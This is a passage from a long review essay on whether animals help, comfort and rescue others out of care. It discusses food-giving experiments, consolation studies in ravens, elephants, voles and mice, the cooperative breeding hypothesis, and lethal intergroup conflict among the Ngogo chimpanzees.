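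Among the corvids, females of cooperatively breeding species landed on the perch more than other females, but cooperative breeding made little difference among males. Males landed more if their species nests in colonies. The result for males held when Horn and colleagues left out any one of the eight species, but the result for females held in only two of the eight reruns. The sex difference fits the hypothesis poorly, because most wild helpers in these cooperative species are male. The researchers suggest that breeding females may give food to keep their helpers around, and that colonial males may give it to show off their rank or win matings, reasons that don't involve care for the recipient.

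The parrot results are even less certain. The eclectus was the only cooperative breeder among the four species, and its lead over the others was not statistically significant (p = 0.091). Two of the five eclectus parrots, along with two galahs, had discovered that stepping on the perch ended the control trials early, which brought forward the next trial in which they could feed themselves. Without those two eclectus, the species delivered food in 49 per cent of trials across all sessions instead of 99 per cent. Not all deliveries in the table count as unprompted, either. The eclectus always landed before a companion had reached the food, and the galahs usually did. The blue-headed macaws did so in only 9 per cent of their deliveries, so they were mostly delivering food to a bird that was already waiting.

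A parrot species' score also seems to depend on which test researchers use and when they run it. In an earlier experiment that Brucks and colleagues describe, African greys passed tokens to partners that could exchange them for food, and blue-headed macaws did not. In the group service task, the macaws scored higher than the greys. When the team repeated the task some weeks later, the greys' deliveries rose from 25 to 83 per cent and the galahs' fell from 78 to 47.

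Behaviour can be labelled prosocial even when it helps no one, as a study of goats shows. Pahl and colleagues built a device that lowered a food dispenser when a goat stood on a platform several steps away. Ten of twelve dwarf goats learned to work it without training. The researchers called a use of the platform selfish if the goat then headed for the food within five seconds, and prosocial if it didn't. By this measure, 66 per cent of uses were selfish and only one goat was clearly prosocial. But in control sessions, when the dispenser was empty and no goat could eat, about half the uses still counted as prosocial. The goats used the platform more when there was food, but they may have been responding to the light and noise that announced it, which were absent from the control sessions.

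Meerkats are the most troublesome case for the hypothesis. They are known for sharing the care of pups, yet Federica Amici and colleagues reported in 2017 that they failed to donate food in an experiment. Verspeek and colleagues list cotton-top tamarins, carrion crows and azure-winged magpies as other cooperative breeders that have failed at least one test. Those three species have all done well in the group service task, so their failures elsewhere may be due more to the test than to the species. Ravens, by contrast, have failed repeatedly. In *Subadult ravens generally don't transfer valuable tokens to conspecifics*, Massen, Lambert and colleagues (2015) found that ravens kept the tokens when they had nothing to gain. In other experiments, ravens were indifferent to whether a partner ate.

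### Tolerance, pair bonds and hunting together

The main alternative to shared care as an explanation is tolerance. According to the self-domestication hypothesis, selection against aggression made some species calmer and more tolerant, much as breeding did for domestic animals, and made them readier to help as a by-product. In the group service task, researchers measure tolerance by offering food one piece at a time and recording how evenly it is divided among the group. More tolerant primate species gave more, but tolerance explained no further variation once the analysis included shared infant care. In corvids, tolerance did not correlate with giving, perhaps because birds kept leaving to hide their food, which gave others a turn.

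The adult bonobos in Verspeek's group delivered nothing, though bonobos should be the species that best fits this hypothesis. Its supporters often present them as the self-domesticated ape, more peaceful than chimpanzees. Among corvids, males gave more in species that nest in colonies, where birds must tolerate close neighbours. Parrots showed the opposite pattern, but only one of the four species nests in colonies.

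The test also favours tolerant species. Food counts as delivered only if a second animal dares to come and take it, so a group in which the dominant animal drives others away will score badly even if its members are willing to pull. This may explain the results for African greys, which landed on the perch in every test trial but delivered less and less food, and shared food the most unevenly of the four parrot species. Tolerance is probably necessary for a high score, but an animal can be tolerant without wanting to feed others.

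In the primate comparison, pair bonds ranked second to infant care as an explanation for unprompted help, though mates didn't generally favour each other. Among the parrots, birds that preened and fed each other more in daily life also gave each other more food in the experiment, and unrelated birds gave more than relatives did. This giving could reflect friendship or courtship. Male eclectus parrots feed breeding females in the wild, and most of the eclectus deliveries in the experiment went from males to females.

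The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that humans became cooperative because they came to depend on partners to get food, perhaps from about two million years ago. In his account, each person then had a stake in keeping good partners alive and well, and people who would not share the spoils fairly lost their partners. The primate study tested whether species that hunt together give more, and they did not. This is a weak test of his idea because the hunters in the sample, chimpanzees and capuchins, can live without hunting. Tomasello's claim is about people who could not get food without each other's help, and no other primate in the study lives like that.

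### Shared care in human evolution

The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argued in *Mothers and Others* (2009) that shared childcare was central to human origins. Other ape mothers look after their infants almost alone, but human mothers have help from fathers, grandparents and others. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2017) estimates that these helpers provide about half of childcare after early infancy, on average across cultures. In Hrdy's account, this help changed both the helpers and the children. Adults needed some motive to look after children who were not their own. Infants had to compete for the attention of several adults, so those that could read moods and win people over had the best chance of surviving. Human babies smile at people from across a room at about six weeks, which infant chimpanzees don't do in their natural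 social life.

In a recent version of the argument, *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues, 2025) proposes that shared care came before large brains. Larger-brained primates grow up more slowly and have fewer offspring. The paper estimates that a primate species with brains larger than about 665 cubic centimetres would reproduce too slowly to avoid extinction if mothers raised their young alone. Brains average 434 cubic centimetres in female gorillas and 1,213 in women. A mother with helpers can wean each child early and conceive again sooner, so our ancestors could have evolved such large brains only once they had help. Studies of fossil teeth point to the same order.

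This is a good argument about when help became necessary, but it can't show what the helpers felt. For evidence of that, the 2025 paper relies on living animals. It describes generosity and shared care as tightly linked in both primates and birds, but the corvid and parrot results are too uneven to support that claim. Some researchers also dispute whether humans should count as cooperative breeders.

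Thornton and McAuliffe (2015), in *Cognitive consequences of cooperative breeding?*, criticised the broader claim that shared care changes how animals think. A year later, in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis*, Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues (2016) saw no reason to expect cooperative breeding to favour better social cognition or larger brains, and no clear evidence that it does. They noted that Burkart and van Schaik had responded to the criticism by raising the possibility that the hypothesis applies only to primates. That would be a serious concession, because it would leave only callitrichids and humans to support the hypothesis. The criticism weakens Hrdy's idea that infants are socially gifted more than her idea that helpers are willing, since feeding another's child takes motivation more than insight.

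Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera propose that interdependence in foraging and shared child care both contributed to human cooperation. Foraging doesn't explain why babies show cooperative skills years before they could hunt or gather, and shared care doesn't explain how humans came to create norms and institutions, which solve problems that infants don't have. The two could have supported each other, since a mother with helpers could forage more and share what she brought back. Human bands also contain several couples and their in-laws, so a readiness to help that began with child care could have spread to many non-relatives.

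### Where shared care evolves

If shared care does encourage unprompted giving, we still need to explain why shared care is so rare. CARTA's *Cooperative Breeding*, an entry in a reference work on human origins, reports it in about 9 per cent of bird species and 3 per cent of mammals, and in no ape but humans. (Estimates for birds run as high as 25 per cent.) Mammals can share less of the care because only mothers produce milk, whereas any adult bird can bring food to the chicks.

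Mating habits matter, as they do in ants and bees, because the more mates a mother has, the less closely related her young are to an older sibling that helps raise them. Charlie Cornwallis and colleagues compared 267 bird species in 2010 and found that cooperative breeding was associated with low promiscuity. In 2012, Dieter Lukas and Tim Clutton-Brock reported that cooperative breeding in mammals had evolved only in lineages that live in pairs, as about one mammal species in twenty does.

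Gibbons live in pairs but don't breed cooperatively, so living in pairs isn't enough to produce shared care. Fluctuating weather and food supplies play a crucial part in its evolution in both birds and mammals, according to Burkart and colleagues (2025), presumably because helpers can save young in a bad year. Early members of our genus lived on dry savannas where food varied widely by season. In mammals, care by fathers may have been a step towards shared care, though biologists dispute this. High relatedness seems to matter less once shared care exists, since superb starlings often help non-relatives.

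These findings only moderately favour the evolutionary-conditions view over the repeated-interaction view. Ravens, bonobos and chimpanzees interact repeatedly with the same companions, yet in these tests they give little or nothing unprompted. The most reliable givers, the callitrichids, breed cooperatively because of an unusual combination of pair living and infants too demanding for one parent. But jackdaws and galahs, which do not breed cooperatively, also gave food. In both species, fathers help mothers tend the young. If care from both parents is enough to make adults generous, the necessary conditions are much more common than cooperative breeding, but it is then unclear why ravens, whose males also feed their young, give so little.

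## Do animals comfort and rescue others because they care?

Ravens rarely feed one another in laboratory tests, but they will sit beside a companion that has just lost a fight. This looks more like care than most food-sharing does, since the loser seems to get only comfort from it. But the visitor may be doing it for its own sake, to calm itself, stay on good terms with a useful ally, or avoid becoming the loser's next target.

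### Comfort after a fight

In 1979 Frans de Waal and Angeline van Roosmalen described captive chimpanzees embracing the losers of fights they had not taken part in, and called this consolation. But chimpanzees touch each other throughout the day, so researchers need to know whether the fight made any difference. They watch the loser for ten minutes after the fight, then watch the same animal for ten minutes at the same time on the next possible day without a fight. Contact counts as early if a bystander makes friendly contact sooner after the fight than on the day without one, for example after 2 minutes rather than 7. If contact has nothing to do with fights, it should come early about as often as it comes late.

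In *Do Ravens Show Consolation?*, Fraser and Bugnyar (2010) applied this method to 152 fights among captive ravens. For the average losing raven, a bystander sat against it, preened it or touched it with its beak earlier than on the control day in 38 per cent of cases, and later in 15 per cent. Bystanders were more likely to make such contact after chases and blows than after mild conflicts, which gave the loser less reason to be upset.

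Studies of captive chimpanzees had suggested two less sympathetic reasons why bystanders approach the loser of a fight. In one group, the bystanders that approached were the ones the loser was most likely to attack, so they may have been protecting themselves. Elsewhere, bystanders were closer to the winner than to the loser, so they may have been making peace on the winner's behalf. Neither explanation fits the ravens, because losers attacked bystanders no more than usual and the bystanders that approached had better relationships with the loser than with the winner. In 6 of 64 cases, another raven attacked the comforter soon afterwards, so approaching a loser may also carry some risk.

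It isn't clear that ravens prefer to comfort their friends. Birds with a close relationship comforted each other most, but they also touch each other most on ordinary days. After Fraser and Bugnyar allowed for this, only relatives still comforted each other more than other birds did. The researchers didn't record calls, so a loser may have called for comfort before its companion came. They also didn't measure whether the contact calmed the loser. Only one of the two chimpanzee studies that had tested for a calming effect found one.

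Elephants rarely fight within their herds, so Plotnik and de Waal (2014), in *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) reassure others in distress*, recorded any sign of alarm at a camp in northern Thailand. They compared 84 such events with control periods. Over the whole study, other elephants made an average of 7.5 first contacts with an elephant in the first minute after it showed distress, compared with 0.4 in the control periods. They touched its face or genitals with their trunks, put a trunk in its mouth and chirped. When at least four elephants were present, they bunched around the distressed elephant in 30 of 42 events and never in the matching control periods.

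Plotnik and de Waal could identify what had upset the first elephant in only 12 of the 84 events, so something the observers missed, such as a distant noise, may have frightened the whole group, with one elephant reacting slightly before the rest. Bystanders also touched each other in 37 of the events, as frightened animals might. Plotnik and de Waal think the delay between the first elephant's reaction and the others' makes a shared fright unlikely, but they accept that it is possible. The raven study does not have this problem, because the observers knew which bird had lost the fight.

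How often animals console each other is not a reliable guide to their species' general temperament. Despite bonobos' peaceful reputation, Jake Brooker, Zanna Clay and colleagues reported in 2025 that bonobos and chimpanzees in African sanctuaries consoled at similar rates overall. This agrees with the results of the food tests. Individuals within each species varied a good deal.

### Catching distress, caring about it and understanding it

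Researchers often call all of this empathy, a term that covers at least three abilities. Emotional contagion means catching another's emotional state. The evidence for it is that a bystander's state changes with the other animal's, even though the bystander was not exposed to the cause. For example, a greylag goose's heart beats faster when it watches its mate or a relative in a conflict. Sympathetic concern means being moved to improve the other's state, so an animal that has it should help even when it could relieve its own distress by walking away. Understanding another's need means knowing what would help, so an animal with this ability should give help that fits the problem, even when the problem is new to it.

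An animal can have one of these without the others. A baby that cries because another baby is crying has caught distress but may have no concern for the other baby. A toddler that offers its own teddy bear to a weeping adult has concern but doesn't really understand the problem. Chimpanzees sometimes show the reverse, understanding what another needs without seeming eager to provide it. Shinya Yamamoto and colleagues reported in 2012 that chimpanzees who could see a neighbour's task would pick out the tool the neighbour needed from a tray of objects, but mostly handed it over only when the neighbour reached for it.

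### Prairie voles

Prairie voles are small North American rodents that live in pairs, raise their young together and sometimes stay to help at their parents' nest. In *Oxytocin-dependent consolation behavior in rodents*, Burkett, Andari and colleagues (2016) separated two cagemates and gave one of them five mild foot shocks over 24 minutes, each with a tone. They then returned it to its partner, which had not seen or felt the shocks. The partner started licking and grooming it sooner, and did so for longer, than after a separation without shocks.

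The grooming calmed the shocked voles. Voles that spent five minutes alone after the shock avoided the exposed arms of a raised maze, a standard sign of anxiety in rodents. Those that spent the five minutes with their partner explored the maze as much as voles that had not been shocked.

Male and female voles both comforted their mates and siblings, and voles also comforted unrelated long-term cagemates. They did not comfort shocked strangers, although they ordinarily groomed strangers as much as familiar voles. This suggests that a shocked vole doesn't simply give off a signal that makes any nearby vole groom it, the way an injured *Megaponera* ant's scent makes nestmates carry it.

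The partners also became stressed. When a clear wall with holes in it separated the two voles, the partner's level of corticosterone, a stress hormone, rose along with the shocked vole's. Differences in the shocked voles' levels accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in their partners' levels. After a separation without shocks, the two voles' levels were almost unrelated. Partners of shocked voles groomed themselves more, as anxious voles do, and froze more when the shocked vole froze at the sound of the tone.

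Demas and Jasnow (2016) point out in *Empathy in prairie voles* that the freezing was slight, rising from 4 seconds to 8. An unfamiliar tone can also make an animal freeze even if no animal nearby is afraid. The hormone result is much harder to dismiss. As Demas and Jasnow say, though, neither result can show whether a vole feels what its partner feels.

Burkett and colleagues found that both voles were stressed when they were reunited after one had been shocked, but only the vole that had not been shocked groomed its partner more. If stress alone caused the extra grooming, both voles should have groomed more. Emotional contagion alone would therefore not predict this difference.

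Blocking the receptors for the hormone oxytocin stopped the voles from comforting. Voles that had the blocker injected into the fluid of the brain groomed their partners as much as usual but no longer gave extra grooming to a shocked one. Injecting it into the anterior cingulate cortex, a region linked to empathy in humans, had the same effect, but injecting it into the region next to it had none. The experiment shows that comforting in voles depends on something more specific than a general interest in company. Oxytocin is not necessary for similar behavior in every species, however. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, found that mice born without oxytocin still groomed a cagemate in pain. In their experiments, the grooming depended on vasopressin, a related hormone.

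Meadow voles are close relatives of prairie voles, but they mate promiscuously, and mothers raise the young alone and for less time. When Burkett and colleagues ran the same test on meadow voles, the voles groomed a shocked companion no more than an unshocked one. This is a problem for the repeated-interaction view, since sharing a cage did not make meadow voles comfort each other. But the two species differ in mating, group life and parental care, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

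### Trapped rats

In the experiment by Bartal, Decety and Mason, a rat spent an hour a day for twelve days in an arena with a cagemate shut in a narrow tube that only the free rat could open. Of 30 rats, 23 learned to open it and then did so regularly. When a second tube held chocolate chips, the rats typically opened both tubes and left some chocolate for the other rat, although they could have eaten it all first.

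A rat might open the tube because it wants company. Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued this in 2014 after varying whether the two rats could meet after a release. Rats freed the captive much more readily when they could then meet it. The rats in the original experiment had kept opening the door even when no contact could follow, but a rat that has learned to open a door for company might keep doing so for a while out of habit.

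The best replies come from experiments that varied the captive's distress instead. Nobuya Sato and colleagues reported in 2015 that rats quickly learned to open a door for a cagemate standing in water, which rats dislike, but did not open it for a dry cagemate, which would have been equally good company. Rats that had been soaked themselves learned faster, and when a different door led to food, rats usually let the wet cagemate out before eating. *Helping behavior in prairie voles* reports the same contrast between soaked and dry companions. In 2020 Stewart Cox and Carmela Reichel found that rats would learn to release a soaked companion even if the two could not meet afterwards.

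So a desire for company can't be the whole explanation, at least when the other animal is wet. It may still explain much of the behaviour in the original test, where the captive was confined but not otherwise harmed. Company also seems to matter in comforting. In *Stranger-directed consolation-like behavior in mice in a test of social decision making*, mice that had been alone for at least a week groomed strangers that had been given shocks, which group-housed mice mostly don't do.

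Curiosity can also look like rescue. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint* argues that mice open tubes because the tubes themselves interest them. Rats left empty tubes shut, so interest in the tube doesn't explain their behaviour, but the mouse study is a good reason not to assume that every animal that opens a door is attempting a rescue.

A null result can mislead in the opposite direction. In *Dynamic Duos?*, Hoffmaster and Vonk (2016) tested all 66 possible pairs of 12 female Jamaican fruit bats in adjoining compartments, where one bat could release the other through a trapdoor by crossing a beam. The bats opened the trapdoor no more often when the other compartment held a bat than when it was empty. One bat opened it 17 times when the compartment was empty and 4 times when it held a companion.

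These bats may be indifferent to trapped companions. But they could cross the beam by accident, and the results don't show that they knew doing so opened the other bat's door. Some hung motionless for most of their trials. Hoffmaster and Vonk also chose not to confine the other bat tightly enough to cause much distress, so a sympathetic bat may have had little to respond to.

### Mice that pull on tongues

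Early in 2025, several teams reported that mice try to rouse unconscious companions. Smithsonian magazine's *Lab mice appear to offer first aid care to their unconscious companions* describes one study in which mice sniffed and groomed an anaesthetised cagemate, then bit at its mouth and, more than half the time, pulled out its tongue. When the researchers had put a harmless object in the unconscious mouse's mouth, the pulling removed it in 80 per cent of cases. The conscious mice had never met an unconscious mouse. According to Live Science's *Mice administer 'first-aid' to friends*, anaesthetised mice recovered faster after this treatment.

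*Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains why tongue-pulling helps. The researchers pinched anaesthetised mice on a hind paw, the back or the tongue, and only pinching the tongue woke them sooner. Nerves from the tongue lead to cells in the brainstem that excite a nearby region controlling wakefulness. When they blocked this pathway, a companion's efforts no longer sped up recovery.

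Mice probably don't understand any of this, and they don't need to. An untrained behaviour that suits the problem so well is more likely to have come from natural selection than from insight, as with carpenter ants' choice of which legs to amputate. Huizhong Whit Tao, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public (2025) that the mice seem to act "deliberately", but they may intend to reach the other mouse's mouth without intending to wake the animal.

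In *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, Arakawa (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the results of the study that Tao worked on. The researchers laid the unconscious mice on their backs, a position mice rarely take when resting or interacting. An exposed, open mouth may be enough to trigger grooming, which then turns into pulling the tongue and removing any obstruction. The dead mice, which also lay on their backs, got the same treatment, while the "sleeping" mice, which lay on their bellies, got very little. To test this fairly, researchers would need to lay the sleeping mice on their backs and some of the unconscious ones on their bellies.

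The teams also report different results. Cao and colleagues found that mice did not pull the tongues of dead companions, while the mice in Tao's study did so for a time. Tao's team saw more rescue attempts towards familiar mice, but Cao's found this preference only in females. These experiments will remain weaker evidence of concern than the vole study until someone separates the effects of posture, familiarity and the recipient's condition.

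### Do comforters just calm themselves?

If distress is contagious, an animal could comfort another to relieve its own distress, and there is good evidence that comforting has this effect. In Burkett's experiment, partners had raised stress hormones when a wall kept them from the shocked vole, but not when they could reach it. Neuroscience News reports that mice tending an anaesthetised companion sped its recovery and lowered their own stress.

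Geng and colleagues tested the idea most directly. They injected a painful substance from bee venom into the back of a mouse's neck, where it couldn't lick itself. Its cagemate groomed it and licked the injured spot, but did less of both if the researchers had added a local anaesthetic. The more the cagemate groomed, the lower both animals' stress hormone levels were after half an hour. A drug that blocks the stress response made the cagemate groom less. Similarly, rats given an anti-anxiety drug mostly stopped freeing trapped cagemates, though they still opened a tube to get chocolate.

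These results show that the helper's own stress partly drives the helping, but not that the helper is seeking its own relief. People who sit with a frightened friend are often frightened themselves and feel better once the friend does, and they might not come if they felt nothing. We would not usually call them selfish. *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving*, a commentary on the mouse experiments, adds that hormone levels at the end of a meeting cannot show either animal's state from moment to moment.

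A better test is to offer the helper an easier way to feel better. In 2019, Joana Carvalheiro and colleagues added a dark compartment to the trapped-rat arena. Rats prefer the dark, so a free rat could retreat there from its struggling cagemate. All but one of the rats with this refuge still learned to open the tube, but they took longer than rats without it. Relief seems to have been only part of the motive, although the rest might have been a desire for company.

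Geng and colleagues also let mice choose between a cagemate in pain and a healthy one, and the mice spent more time with the one in pain. If they had merely disliked its distress, they should have gone to the healthy one. This is some of the best evidence of concern in a rodent, but it is not conclusive, because a mouse may have reason to inspect an injured companion for signs of danger. *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice* (Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues, 2026) mentions preparing for a possible threat as one of the selfish motives that critics have proposed for rodent rescues.

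The brain mechanism also gives some reason for caution. When Geng's team used light to switch on certain vasopressin-sensitive cells, mice promptly groomed cagemates that were not in pain, and they made licking movements at nothing when no companion was present. They focused their licking on one spot only when the other mouse was sore there. The cells seem to drive grooming, while information about the other animal guides where they groom.

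Animals may benefit from comforting useful partners and still do it because they care. Ravens' close companions support them in fights, and a prairie vole needs its mate to help raise the young. Selection could therefore favour comforting the animals one depends on, and concern for them may be what motivates the comforting. If a vole were instead motivated by its mate's usefulness, it would have to groom its mate now to get help with the pups later. This is less likely than concern, because rodents are poor at waiting even a few seconds for food.

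### From offspring to adults

In 2002 Stephanie Preston and de Waal proposed that perceiving another's state automatically produces a similar state in the observer, and that more demanding forms of empathy build on this response. They traced its importance in mammals partly to parental care. A mother that is upset by her infant's cries will feed and warm it sooner than one that is not, so selection favours mothers that get upset. On this account, concern for adults is the same response that mothers have to their infants.

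The proposal predicts that comforting adults and caring for young should share brain circuits. UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others* describes how Fangmiao Sun, Weizhe Hong and colleagues tested this. Mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time grooming stressed adults, and general sociability did not explain the link. The researchers then looked at the medial preoptic area, a region long associated with parenting, and labelled the cells that were active during pup care. When they silenced those cells, the mice groomed stressed adults less.

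The paper's abstract, in Neuroscience News' *Brain's Parenting Hub Redirects Care Toward Peers*, reports that cells active while mice comforted adults were also necessary for grooming pups. Both kinds of care used a pathway to the brain's reward system and released dopamine there. But the cells involved in comforting adults overlapped only partly with those involved in caring for pups, so comforting an adult is not simply misdirected parenting.

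This is strong evidence that caring for young and comforting adults share brain circuitry, but weaker evidence about which came first, because a mouse's brain today can't show the order in which its abilities evolved. It is still most plausible that the circuit first evolved for parental care, because mammals that live alone as adults must care for their young, whereas few if any mammals comfort adults but neglect their young. If the circuit had evolved for adult companions instead, we would need to explain why solitary mothers have it.

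Parental care can't be enough to produce consolation, however. Meadow vole mothers nurse their pups, yet meadow voles don't comfort one another. Fraser and Bugnyar cite a study in which Japanese macaque mothers showed no sign of distress after their offspring were attacked and didn't try to console them. If parental care led to consolation by itself, we would most expect to see it between a mother and her offspring. De Waal and others have suggested that macaques lack the necessary empathy, but in some monkey societies with strict hierarchies, being seen with a victim may also be dangerous.

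Upbringing also affects whether animals comfort others. Clay and de Waal reported in 2013 that young bonobos raised by their mothers were more likely to comfort others than orphans were. *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior* describes mice that stayed with their mothers until weaning and then lived alone. As adults, they sniffed a stressed mouse as much as other mice did but didn't give it extra grooming. The orphans had lost their mothers and the mice had lacked companions, so the ability to comfort others may need both family and companions to develop.

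## Are animals that care for their group hostile to outsiders?

Prairie voles comfort a cagemate that has been given an electric shock, but they don't comfort a stranger. Some species also attack outsiders. Chimpanzees at Ngogo, in Uganda, have embraced one another before facing a neighbouring community, and they have killed neighbours they caught. Biologists call this combination of self-sacrificing help within a group and hostility to other groups parochial altruism. Hostility might help care evolve, if groups whose members helped each other and attacked their neighbours replaced groups that did neither. Or it might be a separate response to competition, in which case animals with little to fight over could care for their companions without being hostile to outsiders.

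### How war could spread altruism

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, make the best-known case for the first possibility. They simulated 20 groups of early human foragers, each with 26 members of one generation. Two genes determine whether a person is altruistic and whether they are parochial, meaning hostile to other groups. An altruist gives up 0.01 units of payoff to produce 0.02, which the whole group shares, so they get back less than a tenth of what they gave up. A tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant member of a group they meet peacefully, for instance through trade, while a parochial person gains nothing. Selection within each group therefore disfavors both altruism and parochialism.

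War can reverse this. Meetings are more likely to turn hostile when either group has more parochial people, but only parochial altruists fight, because non-altruists won't risk death for the group. The chance that a hostile meeting becomes a war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters. Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other are fighters. Then one in five hostile meetings becomes a war, and 14 per cent of the fighters on each side die. The war ends either in a draw or in a win for the stronger group, which then also kills half the survivors on the other side and replaces them with its own offspring.

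A parochial altruist would still expect more offspring if they dropped either their altruism or their hostility to outsiders, even allowing for their share of the spoils of war. The traits spread because evenly matched groups avoid war, so most victories are over groups with fewer fighters, and the children who replace the losers come from groups full of parochial altruists. Neither trait does well alone, because tolerant altruists never conquer anyone, while parochial people who aren't altruists lose the benefits of trade and won't fight.

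The simulated populations spent most of their time in either a peaceful or a warlike state. In the peaceful state, about 15 per cent of people were altruists and 15 per cent were parochial (hostile to outsiders), and in the warlike state both figures were about 85 per cent. A population could switch from peace to war in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

The warlike state requires war to kill about 3.6 per cent of the population in each generation. Choi and Bowles cite an estimate for early humans that is more than three times as high, which leaves the model some room for error, though not a great deal. Anthropologists dispute how common war was among early foragers. In 2013 Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 killings in 21 mobile forager societies and found that lone individuals had committed more than half of them. Most of the deaths came from accidents, family disputes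 and personal quarrels. Their study suggests that researchers should not count every violent death as a war death, but it doesn't give a death rate, so it can't show that early wars killed too few people for the model to work.

A more serious limitation is that Choi and Bowles gave altruism almost no way to spread except through war. To isolate the effect of war, they fixed the size of each group except after a conquest, so a group of altruists could not grow by being better fed. The siderophore-producing bacteria faced the same problem when every tube contributed equally to the next round. Choi and Bowles also left out preferential help for close relatives. Their model shows that war could have been enough to spread altruism, but it can't show that war was necessary. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* mentions two rival explanations for human cooperation that don't require an enemy,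 shared breeding and the demands of foraging.

The model also leaves out anyone who lives peacefully with neighbours but fights if they attack, since its tolerant altruists never fight. A population of such defenders might keep both its altruism and its trade, so leaving them out may make hostility look more necessary than it is.

Even in the model, altruism and hostility to outsiders are separate traits. Children inherit the gene for each independently, so a parochial altruist and a tolerant non-altruist have children of all four types in equal numbers. War keeps both traits common in the population, but neither trait causes the other. Choi and Bowles also say that teaching and experience can readily redirect human parochialism, and that they have no evidence that such genes exist.

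### Killing at the border

Chimpanzees provide the best evidence that attacking neighbours can benefit the attackers. In 2014, Michael Wilson and colleagues pooled records from 18 chimpanzee communities and counted 152 observed, inferred or suspected killings, about two-thirds of them in attacks on other communities. *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* reports that killing rates rose with the number of males in a community and with population density. The Ngogo community killed 1.38 outsiders a year, the highest rate in any long-term study, followed by a community at Loango in Gabon with 0.8.

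*Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) measures what the Ngogo chimpanzees gained after attacking their neighbours. Between 1998 and 2008 they killed 21 of them, 13 in an area to the north-east. In 2009 they expanded into 6.4 square kilometres of that area, enlarging their territory by 22 per cent. Females had 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after. An infant's chance of dying before the age of three fell from 41 to 8 per cent. At the rates after the expansion, a female that lived to 50 would raise 7.4 offspring to the age of three, compared with 2.2 at the earlier rates.

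This was one expansion by one community, and there were so few infants that the size of the fall in their deaths is very uncertain. But fruit was no more plentiful afterwards, so a run of good years probably doesn't explain the change. Females had more land to feed on, and there were fewer neighbours left to kill their infants. Males, who did nearly all the killing of neighbours, also benefited because males in the group fathered all the infants. Human disturbance, which some researchers blame for chimpanzee violence, is an unlikely cause at Ngogo, where the forest is relatively undisturbed and no human settlement borders the territory.

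A male chimpanzee that patrols the border risks injury for gains that the whole community shares, so something must motivate him to go. In 2017, Liran Samuni and colleagues looked for part of the explanation by measuring oxytocin in the urine of wild chimpanzees at Taï, in Ivory Coast. Levels were high after hunts and higher still after conflict with outsiders. Samuni told Labroots that neither the degree of threat nor friendly contact between group members explained the rise. According to the Max Planck Society's *Oxytocin enhances social affiliation in chimpanzee groups*, the same hormone helps mammal mothers bond with their infants and defend them.

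The best biological evidence for a link between care and hostility concerns the hormone oxytocin. Triki, Daughters and De Dreu (2022), in *Oxytocin has ‘tend-and-defend’ functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates*, propose that oxytocin and its equivalents in fish and birds increase both concern for group members and willingness to fight for them. But a mother that attacks a predator does so because it threatens her infant, not because she is hostile to outsiders in general. If chimpanzees' border patrols involve the same response, care may help to explain why the chimpanzees support each other in a fight, but not why the fight happens.

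Fighting between groups does not seem to have made chimpanzees especially generous within their own groups. They gave far less than lion tamarins in the food-giving experiments, and they console one another about as often as bonobos, which are far less hostile to their neighbours. If hostility were an important source of care, chimpanzees should be more caring than bonobos.

### When companions become enemies

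The Ngogo chimpanzees later turned on each other. For twenty years, researchers had watched them live as a single community with two loose clusters, Western and Central. ScienceBlog's *Chimpanzee Civil War Rewrites What We Know About Violence* reports that about 29 per cent of the chimpanzees changed cluster from one year to the next, and that 44 per cent of the infants born between 2004 and 2014 had parents from different clusters. On 24 June 2015, a Western party heard Central chimpanzees nearby, fell silent and then ran, and the Central party chased them. John Mitani had not seen anything like this in his two decades of studying the community.

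Sandel, He and colleagues (2026) documented in *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* that the chimpanzees had split into two separate groups by 2018. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026) gives their sizes as 83 in the Western group and 107 in the Central group. The smaller group did the killing. According to Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’*, Western chimpanzees killed seven Central males and 17 infants between 2018 and 2024. Another 14 Central males disappeared without showing signs of illness, so the true number of killings may be higher.

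The only earlier report of such a split came from Gombe, in Tanzania, in the 1970s. Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'* reports that males from one faction killed a female and all six males in the other over four years. Critics could blame the feeding at Gombe, where people had been giving the chimpanzees bananas, but nobody fed the chimpanzees at Ngogo.

This is a problem for the repeated-interaction view of kindness. These animals had shared a territory for decades, and many had mated across the clusters, yet within three years of the split some were killing the others. A defender of the view could answer that the two clusters had stopped interacting before the killing began. Several adult males that may have linked the clusters died in 2014, and after 2015 the clusters increasingly avoided each other. This answer is reasonable, but it makes kindness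 between companions depend on continued contact, and human friends who lose touch don't usually become a danger to each other's children.

Aaron Sandel, who led the study, suspects that the community's unusual size, competition for food and mates, and a change of alpha male also strained the relationships. He warns against calling the conflict a civil war, but argues that if chimpanzees can divide and kill without language, ethnicity or ideology, these may matter less in human conflict than people think. The comparison is suggestive, but a single split can't show which of the strains mattered at Ngogo, let alone which matter in human wars.

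### Fighting without solidarity

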